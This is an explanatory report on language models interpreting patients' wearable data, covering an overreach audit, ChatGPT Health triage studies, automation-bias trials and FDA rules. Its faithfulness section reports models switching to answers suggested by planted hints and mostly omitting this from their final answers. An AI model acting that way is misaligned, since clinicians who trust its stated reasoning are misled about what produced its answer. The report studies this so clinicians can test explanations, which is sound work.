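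Unsupported causes were the most common type of error in every data set. The models rarely confused the order of events. They usually described the unusual day correctly, then added stress, fatigue or a disrupted routine as the reason. The prompts partly explain this, since both asked what might have contributed to the day. Clinicians who ask "why" can expect similar answers.

Errors of time order were rare, so four of the sixteen questions almost always added zero, which makes the overall scores look smaller. The table shows the average score under the open prompt, then under the evidence-bounded prompt.

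| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

The evidence-bounded prompt helped GPT-5-nano most, cutting its average from more than three forms of overreach per explanation to about 1.3. Qwen barely improved, so a prompt that works well with one model may do little for another. These averages don't show what share of explanations overreach. An average of 1.3 could mean that nearly every explanation has one or two forms of overreach, or that a third have four and the rest have none.

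Some explanations still overreached under the strict rules. One student had been almost inactive and had slept nearly 14 hours. Llama wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively but still offered interpretations, and Claude marked 5 of the 16 forms of overreach. GPT-5-nano did better with a similar case, in which another student had hardly moved and had slept more than 11 hours. It described the values and compared them with the previous days without naming a cause, and scored 0.

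### Why more data did not reliably help

The open-prompt score for speculation fell between the lowest and highest levels of evidence in GLOBEM (from 0.164 to 0.125) and CollegeExperience (from 0.165 to 0.102). In StudentLife, it was practically the same at all three levels (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168).

Those two declines came from Llama and Qwen. GPT-5-nano's scores rose slightly from the lowest to the highest level in all three data sets, for example from 0.193 to 0.215 in GLOBEM. Llama's fell to 0.016 in both GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, or about one marked form in every four explanations. That may reflect caution, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, or such a small model may produce a list of values when its input gets long. The score can't distinguish the two, because a response that explains nothing contains no forms to mark and so also scores low.

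Extra data can also make an unsupported explanation seem plausible. If the calendar has a deadline in the same week as a bad night, "academic pressure" becomes an obvious explanation, although the calendar doesn't show that the student was worried about the deadline. The audit didn't test clinical context, but the same thing could happen when a clinician mentions a bereavement or a new job.

Data can be impossible as well as incomplete. One GLOBEM student was recorded as sleeping 25.67 hours on 6 April 2018, and the processing flagged this as unusually *little* sleep for that student. GPT-5-nano described the value as an anomaly and then suggested possible causes. Claude marked 6 of the 16 forms for unsupported causes and excessive certainty, but the rubric has no question about whether the data make sense. Someone who had read that row before pasting it would have seen that the value was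 impossible and stopped.

### How far to trust the audit

None of the models tested was a frontier model. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B are small, and GPT-5-nano is a low-cost version of GPT-5. A larger model might stay closer to the data, or it might write more persuasive stories. GPT-5-nano had the highest open-prompt score in every data set, so newer models don't necessarily overreach less.

The scoring is also uncertain. Two members of the team independently rated 100 of the explanations and agreed on whether an explanation overreached at all in 75% of cases. They agreed on 86.3% of individual questions, but most answers are "no", and two people who each answered "yes" to 12% of the questions at random would agree on 79%. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the overall benefit of the evidence-bounded prompt in any data set. Random disagreement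 mostly averages out over thousands of explanations, but the score for a single explanation is unreliable.

Zhu and colleagues report how often the two people agreed with each other but not how often they agreed with Claude. Claude also received the name of the prompt with each explanation, so it could tell which explanations were supposed to be evidence-bounded. This may have exaggerated the difference between the prompts. GPT-5-nano's improvement is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the smaller changes are more doubtful.

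All the data came from students, and no students or clinicians read the explanations. The audit measured only whether the data supported an explanation, because nobody knew the true reason for most of the unusual days.

### Writing an evidence-bounded prompt

Even with these doubts, an evidence-bounded prompt costs nothing and probably helps. A version for a clinician might read:

> Use only the table and the notes above. First list what the table shows, with dates and values. Then list any interpretations separately, and name the columns that support each one. Say which relevant measurements are missing. Do not name a cause, a feeling or a disorder unless the table records it. If the table does not show why something changed, write "the data do not show why".

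This wording is an adaptation and was not tested in the audit. It omits an original rule that told the model to use phrases such as "may suggest" when the evidence was weak. That rule makes an explanation less certain, but it also lets the model name a cause without evidence as long as it hedges. In the audit, the strict prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence.

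Because the prompt excludes guesses, the explanation may leave out one that would have helped. A clinician who wants ideas can ask for them afterwards in a separate message and treat the answer as a list of questions for the patient.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

When a clinician asks a model how it reached an interpretation, the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. A language model writes piece by piece, and each piece can depend on anything earlier in the conversation, so the answer can depend on a remark in the prompt that the stated reasoning never mentions. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Reasoning can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful.

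When the prompt included the diagnostic criteria, GPT-4 answered "yes" for almost any table. It listed steps and hours of sleep as reasons, but these probably had little influence on the answer, because very different values led to the same one.

Researchers test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers look for an acknowledgement of the hint in the model's reasoning.

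Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models followed such cues without mentioning them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a larger 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both are reasoning models, which write out long working notes before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models still mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

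Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. They acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that tested sycophancy, the type closest to a clinician's own suspicion. Three scoring methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

The difference between the models' working notes and their final answers was even larger. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the notes acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer would leave out most of the notes anyway. Either way, a clinician who reads only the final answer would usually not learn that the hint had mattered.

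*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the prompt included a hint that a wrong option was correct, GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two almost never did. Following a hint can be reasonable if the person giving it seems to know the answer. The problem is that the explanation then presents the choice as the result of medical reasoning.

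A clinician's suspicion, such as "I wonder whether she is relapsing", can shape an explanation in the same way without appearing in it, so reading the explanation more carefully won't reveal the influence.

### What happens when researchers delete a reason

Researchers also test faithfulness by deleting a stated reason from the question and asking again. Afolabi and colleagues found that removing one reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six other models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 medical exam questions, then removed each concept in turn. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts, and least often for symptoms, at 19.2%.

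The other 77% or 90% of the reasons may still have influenced the answers. If five findings all point to pneumonia, a doctor who used all five would still diagnose pneumonia after losing one. Researchers using a deletion test would count that finding as unused. Hint experiments avoid this problem because the researchers see the answer change when they add the hint.

Bolla and colleagues also report that correct answers depended less on the cited concepts than wrong answers did (21.2% compared with 39.8%). The more consistently a model answered a question, the less its cited concepts mattered. They see this as a sign that models take shortcuts and then justify them. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because a model that alternates between two answers will sometimes switch on a second try even with nothing deleted. In the test, that switch would be counted as an effect of deleting the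 concept.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes hint experiments, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also argues that searching for particular words can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence. Its experiments used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish whether these criticisms hold for large models.

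All these experiments used questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A page of observations about a patient's month has no single answer that a hint could flip, so the percentages don't apply to this design. The advice in the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) probably does apply. The review concludes that nobody can establish whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, however complete and correct it is. One has to change the input and see what happens to the output.

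### Tests a clinician can run

The tests below need only a chat program and the table. They can expose a weak interpretation, but one that passes them all may still be weak.

The clinician asks the model to separate observation from inference in two columns, one for what the table shows and one for what it might mean. From GPT-4's sample response, "phone at home for 1,240 minutes on 12 May" would go in the first column and "social withdrawal" in the second. Two people with the same table should be able to agree on everything in the first column, so "irregular sleep" belongs there only if it comes with a range of hours.

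This test identifies inferences with no observation beside them. It doesn't show whether the remaining inferences are right or stop the model from making them. In the case with the impossible 25.67 hours of sleep, GPT-5-nano kept observations and interpretations separate but still scored 6 out of 16.

**Ask what would contradict the story.** A suitable query is:

> For each interpretation, which values in this table would count against it? Name the columns and say whether any such values occur.

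Days spent mostly away from home, for example, might count against an interpretation of social withdrawal. The student's 5 minutes at home on 19 May would then be evidence against it. If the model can't give any value that would count against an interpretation, the table can't support that interpretation.

The model has already seen the table, so it may choose conditions that the data happen to meet. Clinicians can avoid this by writing down their own conditions first. An interpretation may also seem correct only because the sensors don't record what would refute it. A student who spent all of 12 May at home with friends might look just as withdrawn in the table as one who saw nobody.

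A clinician can check an interpretation by repeating the question in a new conversation with the same table and prompt. Any memory feature should be turned off so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. If the model attributes a pattern to stress the first time and a change of routine the second, the data probably don't support one explanation over the other.

Three repeats are a reasonable number, because a cause that a model names in half of its answers will appear in all three only one time in eight. But a cause that appears every time may just be the model's usual explanation for a bad night. With the diagnostic criteria in the prompt, GPT-4 would probably have answered "yes" for the same student repeatedly.

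A model that is asked the same question repeatedly may reach the same conclusion for different reasons. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, the models gave their most common answer in 73% to 96% of the runs, depending on the model. The concepts they cited overlapped by only 3% to 14%, although some of the difference may come from different wording for the same concept. A clinician who repeats a question should therefore compare the supporting dates and values in each answer as well as the conclusions.

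Asking a second model has similar limits. Pairs of models in the same study agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Two models can also agree because they were trained on similar texts, which often link poor sleep with stress.

A clinician can test an explanation by deleting the data it cites and asking again in a new conversation. For example, if the model attributes low mood to short nights, the clinician can delete the sleep columns. If the model still suggests low mood but cites another column, the sleep data were not needed for that suggestion. This is the closest a clinician can get to the deletion experiments, and it has the same flaw, because several columns may each be enough to support the interpretation. The answer may also change by chance, so it helps to run both versions of the table two or three times.

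To check an interpretation, the clinician can start a new conversation and ask the model the same question about data from a month that the patient says went well. Neither prompt should reveal which month is which. If the model reports "possible social withdrawal" in both, the phrase doesn't distinguish a bad month from a good one, and the clinician can ignore it.

Comparing the model's interpretations of good and bad months is probably the most informative of the tests, because it uses the patient's real data and would expose a model that finds symptoms in everything, as it would have exposed GPT-4's "yes". It requires earlier records from the same device and preferably the same season, since a student's data will differ between June and January for many reasons unrelated to health. Using two or three good months limits the effect of an unusual one. If the interpretation appears only in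 the bad month, the comparison shows that something in the data changed, but the patient still has to explain why.

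## When the explanation goes unchecked

The checks described so far require someone who has the table, time and a reason to doubt the explanation. A patient who connects a watch to a chatbot at home usually has only the explanation. A clinician may also have the table but not look at it.

### Patients on their own: ChatGPT Health

OpenAI opened a waiting list for ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users could connect medical records, wearable devices and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about test results, diets or workouts. OpenAI did not intend the feature to give formal diagnoses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). On 23 July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the release to users in the United States. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) specifies adults, on the web and iOS. Schwartz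 (2026) reported the Android release on 24 November in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*.

The July version runs on newer models than the January one. Free users get GPT-5.5 Instant and subscribers get GPT-5.6 Sol, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health Feature for All US Adults*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Rolls Out ChatGPT Health In US* (2026) reports that more than 70% of health conversations during testing took place outside the dedicated area, so ChatGPT can now also use connected data in ordinary conversations if the user permits it. Someone who wants help planning a week of dinners may get an unrequested remark based on their watch data and have no particular reason to check it.

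### One reporter's ten years of data

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, joined the waiting list in January and connected ten years of Apple Watch data to ChatGPT, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) reprints his column. When he first asked a general question about recommendations and red flags, ChatGPT praised his sleep and activity and suggested that he ask his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, it gave him an F.

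Fowler asked whether he really deserved to fail. ChatGPT replied that the grade was a crude assessment based only on device data, and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. With the records, the grade rose to a D. He kept repeating the question and got grades ranging from F to B. Across conversations, ChatGPT failed to retain his age, gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left out blood tests it had access to.

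ChatGPT based much of the poor grade on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, which can be far off for any one person, although it also had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. It gave weight to heart rate variability too. When Fowler asked for a chart of his resting heart rate, it showed big swings whenever he had got a new watch. ChatGPT had treated these swings as changes in his health. The "notable increase" in its first answer may have resulted partly from a change of device.

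Fowler's doctor rejected the F. He thought Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who studies AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless". OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce such wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave Fowler a C, and its grades varied less, between a C and a B-.

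This was one person's test of an early version, and a watch can't support a letter grade for heart health. But "How am I doing?" is what most people would want to know, and ChatGPT answered it, though it could have declined to answer, as it did when asked at what age Fowler might die. Fowler liked it for plots and narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts his account with the very different experience of a federal health adviser whose daughter has a rare disease.

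Fowler found the problems by asking the same question many times and looking at the chart behind a claim. Few patients would do either. He also had a doctor who replied and a well-known cardiologist to call.

### How well chatbots judge urgency

The controlled studies mostly concern triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played the symptoms down. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines. Of the 960 responses, 480 were to cases with a single correct level:

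| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the least and most urgent ones. In 65% of responses about complaints that people could safely watch at home, it recommended seeing a doctor, though it never recommended going to an emergency department. In 33 of the 64 responses about emergencies, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

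The 33 errors came from four emergency vignettes based on only two cases, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so they don't mean that the model would miss half of all emergencies. The asthma case produced 28 of them. The model made no such error in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. It seems to be weaker when the danger depends on how the illness is developing.

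In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you’re not ventilating well" and then argued that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. A patient would need medical training to see that the calm conclusion is inconsistent with the correct fact before it.

Adding findings reduced false alarms but did not help with the emergencies. For minor complaints, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 61 of 64 responses without findings and 22 of 64 with them. For emergencies, it recommended too little care in 15 of 32 responses without findings and 18 of 32 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

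One case that should particularly worry mental health clinics involved a 27-year-old who reported thinking about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only his symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal test results. A clinician can't tell from normal blood tests whether someone will take an overdose. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test watch data, but a week of ordinary step counts might have the same effect.

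Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 7 of 150 responses, including 4 of the 50 (8%) about high-risk situations. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 of its 50 high-risk responses and Grok 4.1 in 11. The drop from 52% in the ChatGPT Health study to 8% here does not measure progress, because the two studies used different cases. With only 50 responses, 8% is also compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%.

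Both studies used prepared text, and real people may get worse results. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which real users under-reported their symptoms and misapplied advice even when it was correct, so they consider their own test lenient. That is plausible, but their prompt also forced ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels. In a normal conversation, it could have asked a question or told the patient which changes to watch for.

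### False alarm and false reassurance

The same tool can cause both false alarms and false reassurance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users have a heart problem that shows in their watch data. The tool warns nine of them and wrongly warns 5% of the other 990. About 50 healthy people then receive a warning, and one ill person hears that everything looks fine.

A false alarm first causes worry. Fowler "freaked out" before he contacted his doctor. Tandon (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals*, quotes a physician whose patient panicked when a chatbot suggested that her mild headache was a "possible brain tumor". The study is weak evidence of how often this happens, because one researcher conducted and interpreted all 12 interviews, but such worry could plausibly lead to needless tests. The patient takes up an appointment, and a doctor who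 can't settle the matter by talking may order a test, which may find a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests. Neither triage study followed patients, so neither shows how many needless tests result.

False reassurance is harder to observe because the patient doesn't come in. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Health is rolling out widely* (2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that dangerous advice from ChatGPT delayed a user's treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The page reports no ruling. False reassurance from watch data could be much less dramatic. A patient with insomnia whose watch counts lying still as sleep could read that they average seven hours a night, conclude they are exaggerating, and cancel the appointment.

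A clinician can lower both risks with a minute of advice. Patients can ask the chatbot for dated observations instead of grades or diagnoses, and bring the records themselves to the appointment. Symptoms should override anything it writes. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers advise people with symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath to seek care directly, and people with thoughts of self-harm to contact a crisis line or go to an emergency department. They do not tell people to stop using these tools altogether.

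### When the clinician misses the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research. A clinician may act on a wrong output or overlook something the output omits. For example, a therapist might read a list of nights with little sleep and never notice that the plot shows no data for the last five days.

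Clinicians were missing software errors before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

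| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the misleading cases. They would have got some of these wrong anyway, since they were wrong about 18% of the time with a correct suggestion. But unless the 12 cases happened to be much harder, difficulty alone can't explain such a large difference between the columns.

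A useful product would be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would make its errors harder to detect from results. If 2% of suggestions were wrong and everything else stayed the same, a very experienced radiologist would be right in 81.6% of cases (0.98 × 82.3% + 0.02 × 45.5%), compared with 82.3% if every suggestion were right. Anyone monitoring overall accuracy would barely notice the difference, but more than half of the wrong suggestions would still end in a wrong rating. The real share might be higher, because people are unlikely to stay as alert when errors are rare.

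The ten correct suggestions at the start have a parallel in this design. A clinician who checks a few step counts and finds them right has good reason to trust the next step count, but little reason to trust the next interpretation.

### Planted errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically.

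Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on a flawed case was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. Participants also had an average of 12 and a half minutes per case, far more than the five or so that clinicians often have to review a patient.

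The trial had no group without a language model. It therefore establishes that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that the physicians would have done better alone. Another study, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes, did have a baseline. In simulated diagnoses by 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, and incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. (The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold.)

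### Trials in which a model helped, or could have

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians do better with advice that is usually right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 physicians, who had an hour for up to six written cases. All could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that physicians took 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

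GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. Physicians with access to GPT-4 could therefore have gotten better answers from it than the ones they gave. Perhaps they asked it the wrong questions, or saw its answer and preferred their own.

Later trials look more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have training in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. In the paper's own experiment, physicians received spoken suggestions while they were still talking to a simulated patient, and the results there also showed a sign of overreliance.

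Clinicians can also reject correct advice. Medical Economics reports a review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. One proposed reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical could therefore make them discard good output as well as bad.

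The models in these trials were good at diagnosing written cases, where the description contains most of what matters. A table of self-tracking data contains far less of it. For example, a model can't determine from a step count that the patient had a funeral to attend. The trials therefore don't show that the model should work alone on self-tracking data, and the benefits they found in diagnosis may not carry over.

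### Does a clinician in the loop make the design safe?

The case for relying on the clinician to catch errors is better than the planted-error trials suggest. Researchers put errors into a third or half of the cases, and they chose errors that mattered. In this design, the clinician also asks the patient about the model's claims instead of accepting a diagnosis from it, so a patient wrongly described as having short nights can answer that he slept well.

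A patient can't independently check a claim that the clinician has already presented as a finding. Few people remember how they slept three weeks ago, and someone who hears "your data show that you were withdrawing" may well agree. A clinician's presence protects the patient only if the clinician has time, access to the raw data, the skill to read them and the authority to reject the model's output.

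Evidence about time comes from another use of language models, drafting replies to patients' messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a health system in New York, whose overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. The software produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to review.

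*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. MIND and Vital Insight showed the same contrast between impressions and measured time. If a manager introduces a tool to shorten appointments, clinicians may have to spend less time checking.

Access to the raw data matters because a wrong explanation can be coherent. One physician whom Tandon interviewed used an AI system that suggested acute kidney failure because the patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was high. He opened the laboratory record and found that the value came from a previous admission. Without the record, he could not have found the error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a program more as its output becomes harder to verify. When a patient brings only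 a printed summary from a chatbot, the clinician has no data to check it against.

Clinicians can sometimes check an explanation against what they already know about a patient instead of against the data. Fowler's doctor could reject an F for heart health without going through 6 million heartbeat measurements because he knew Fowler's risk. A therapist who reads that a new patient's movement patterns have become "less varied" has no comparable knowledge to check this against.

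Skill is the hardest condition to meet. The mammogram experiment tested people with formal training in reading mammograms, and the least experienced accepted wrong suggestions most often. Clinicians have no equivalent training in location entropy or screen time, so most would probably be closer to the inexperienced readers. Skill can also fade. Medical Economics mentions that endoscopists lost proficiency after working with AI-assisted colonoscopy, and some of the clinicians interviewed in 2023 feared they would lose skills by letting a model write their notes.

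The trials provide the least evidence about authority, because participants could ignore the advice without consequences. In a clinic, an explanation may go into the patient's record automatically, and a supervisor may later ask why nobody followed up its warning. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, clinicians will accept more outputs. Clinicians do intervene when they are free to decide. In the review of messaging studies, they rarely used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. The law can make a clinician responsible for oversight, but this does not by itself provide the time or data to carry it out.

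A therapist who has a month of data in a table, half an hour and a patient who keeps a diary could meet all four conditions. A doctor who sees a two-line summary between appointments meets almost none of them, yet "a clinician reviews every output" would describe both cases.

### Countermeasures

The best direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this randomized trial, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a green, amber or red light with an accuracy rating calculated from the ratings of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations.

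The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. Because physicians received the benchmark figure and the lights together, the trial can't show which helped. The lights also depend on the other models detecting the error. That may work for a wrong diagnosis in a standard case, but it is less promising for a claim that poor sleep reflects stress, because several models could rate the same unsupported explanation green.

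Such a signal is better suited to numbers. Software could run the spreadsheet check automatically and mark mismatches in red, without another model's opinion. Interpretations could carry a plain label such as "the data do not show why". The nudge trial tested neither idea, but both would direct the clinician's attention to particular claims, which is probably part of what the lights did.

Training alone isn't enough. The physicians in Pakistan completed 20 hours of it and still had a 14-point loss. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Training could also start earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with practice using a chatbot, and notes that evidence on such teaching is still limited. For self-tracking data, practice with wrong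 explanations of real tables seems more useful than general lectures about hallucination.

Asking the model to explain itself is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in incorrect recommendations. In the design described here, the model's output is already an explanation, so adding more explanation gives the clinician more to believe. Showing the source data lets the clinician find something that contradicts the text. Linking each claim to the relevant rows would help, provided that the surrounding rows are visible too, because three highlighted short nights look less convincing when the clinician can also see 25 ordinary ones.

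None of these trials isolated the effect of looking at the plots and writing down a view before reading the explanation. The habit takes only a few minutes per patient, but it may be less helpful for clinicians who can't interpret the plots, since they would have no firm view of their own before reading the explanation.

A clinic can test its own safeguards by repeating the trials on a small scale. Someone takes 20 old, anonymized explanations, plants one error in each of ten (five wrong numbers and five unsupported causes), and carefully checks that the other ten are sound. Staff then review all 20 with their usual data and time, knowing only that some may contain errors. Their responses to the unaltered explanations show whether they also reject good output. If staff catch four of the ten planted errors, the clinic has a rough measure of how much protection its reviewers provide, and it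 can repeat the exercise after giving them more time or a better view of the data.

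## Deciding whether to use such a tool in practice

Before putting any patient's data into such a tool, a clinic needs to know whether the law treats the tool as a medical device, where the data will go, and who is responsible for mistakes. It then needs to test the tool on its own records. This section describes the law as of late 2026. A lawyer should confirm how it applies to the particular product, because much depends on what the maker says the product is for.

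### When US law treats the software as a device

In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. Under the statute, which govinfo publishes, the software must meet four conditions:

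1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system".
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

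The third condition rules out software that advises patients. All four conditions concern what the maker intends, so the same language model can count as a device in one case and not in another. A therapist who pastes a table into a general chat program has not made a device, but a company that sells the same model to clinics for interpreting watch data may have made one.

In January 2026, the FDA's commissioner told Fox News that "we're not going to outrun that lion", referring to tools like ChatGPT that simply provide information (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). His remark was about enforcement and does not change the statute or a clinician's duty to the patient.

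### A month of heart rate data

The first condition is the hardest to apply to self-tracking data. FDA interprets it in a guidance document that is not legally binding, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal or from a signal acquisition system, meaning one that measures something in or on the body for a medical purpose. A single blood pressure reading at an appointment generally isn't a pattern, but the readings of a continuous glucose sensor are.

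The first four examples below come from the guidance. The fifth comes from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March public briefing.

| What the software reads | What it produces | FDA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease | A list of follow-up options for the clinician | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
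| Daily heart rate, blood oxygen or other output from a wearable | A prediction of hospitalization for heart failure | Device, because the output is specific and urgent |
| Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen | An alert that the patient is getting worse | Device, for the same reasons and because the readings form a pattern |
| Glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes | A warning of low blood glucose | Device, for the same reasons as the hourly alert |
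| A short voice recording | Recommendations about a mental health condition | Probably a device, because it analyzes a signal or pattern |

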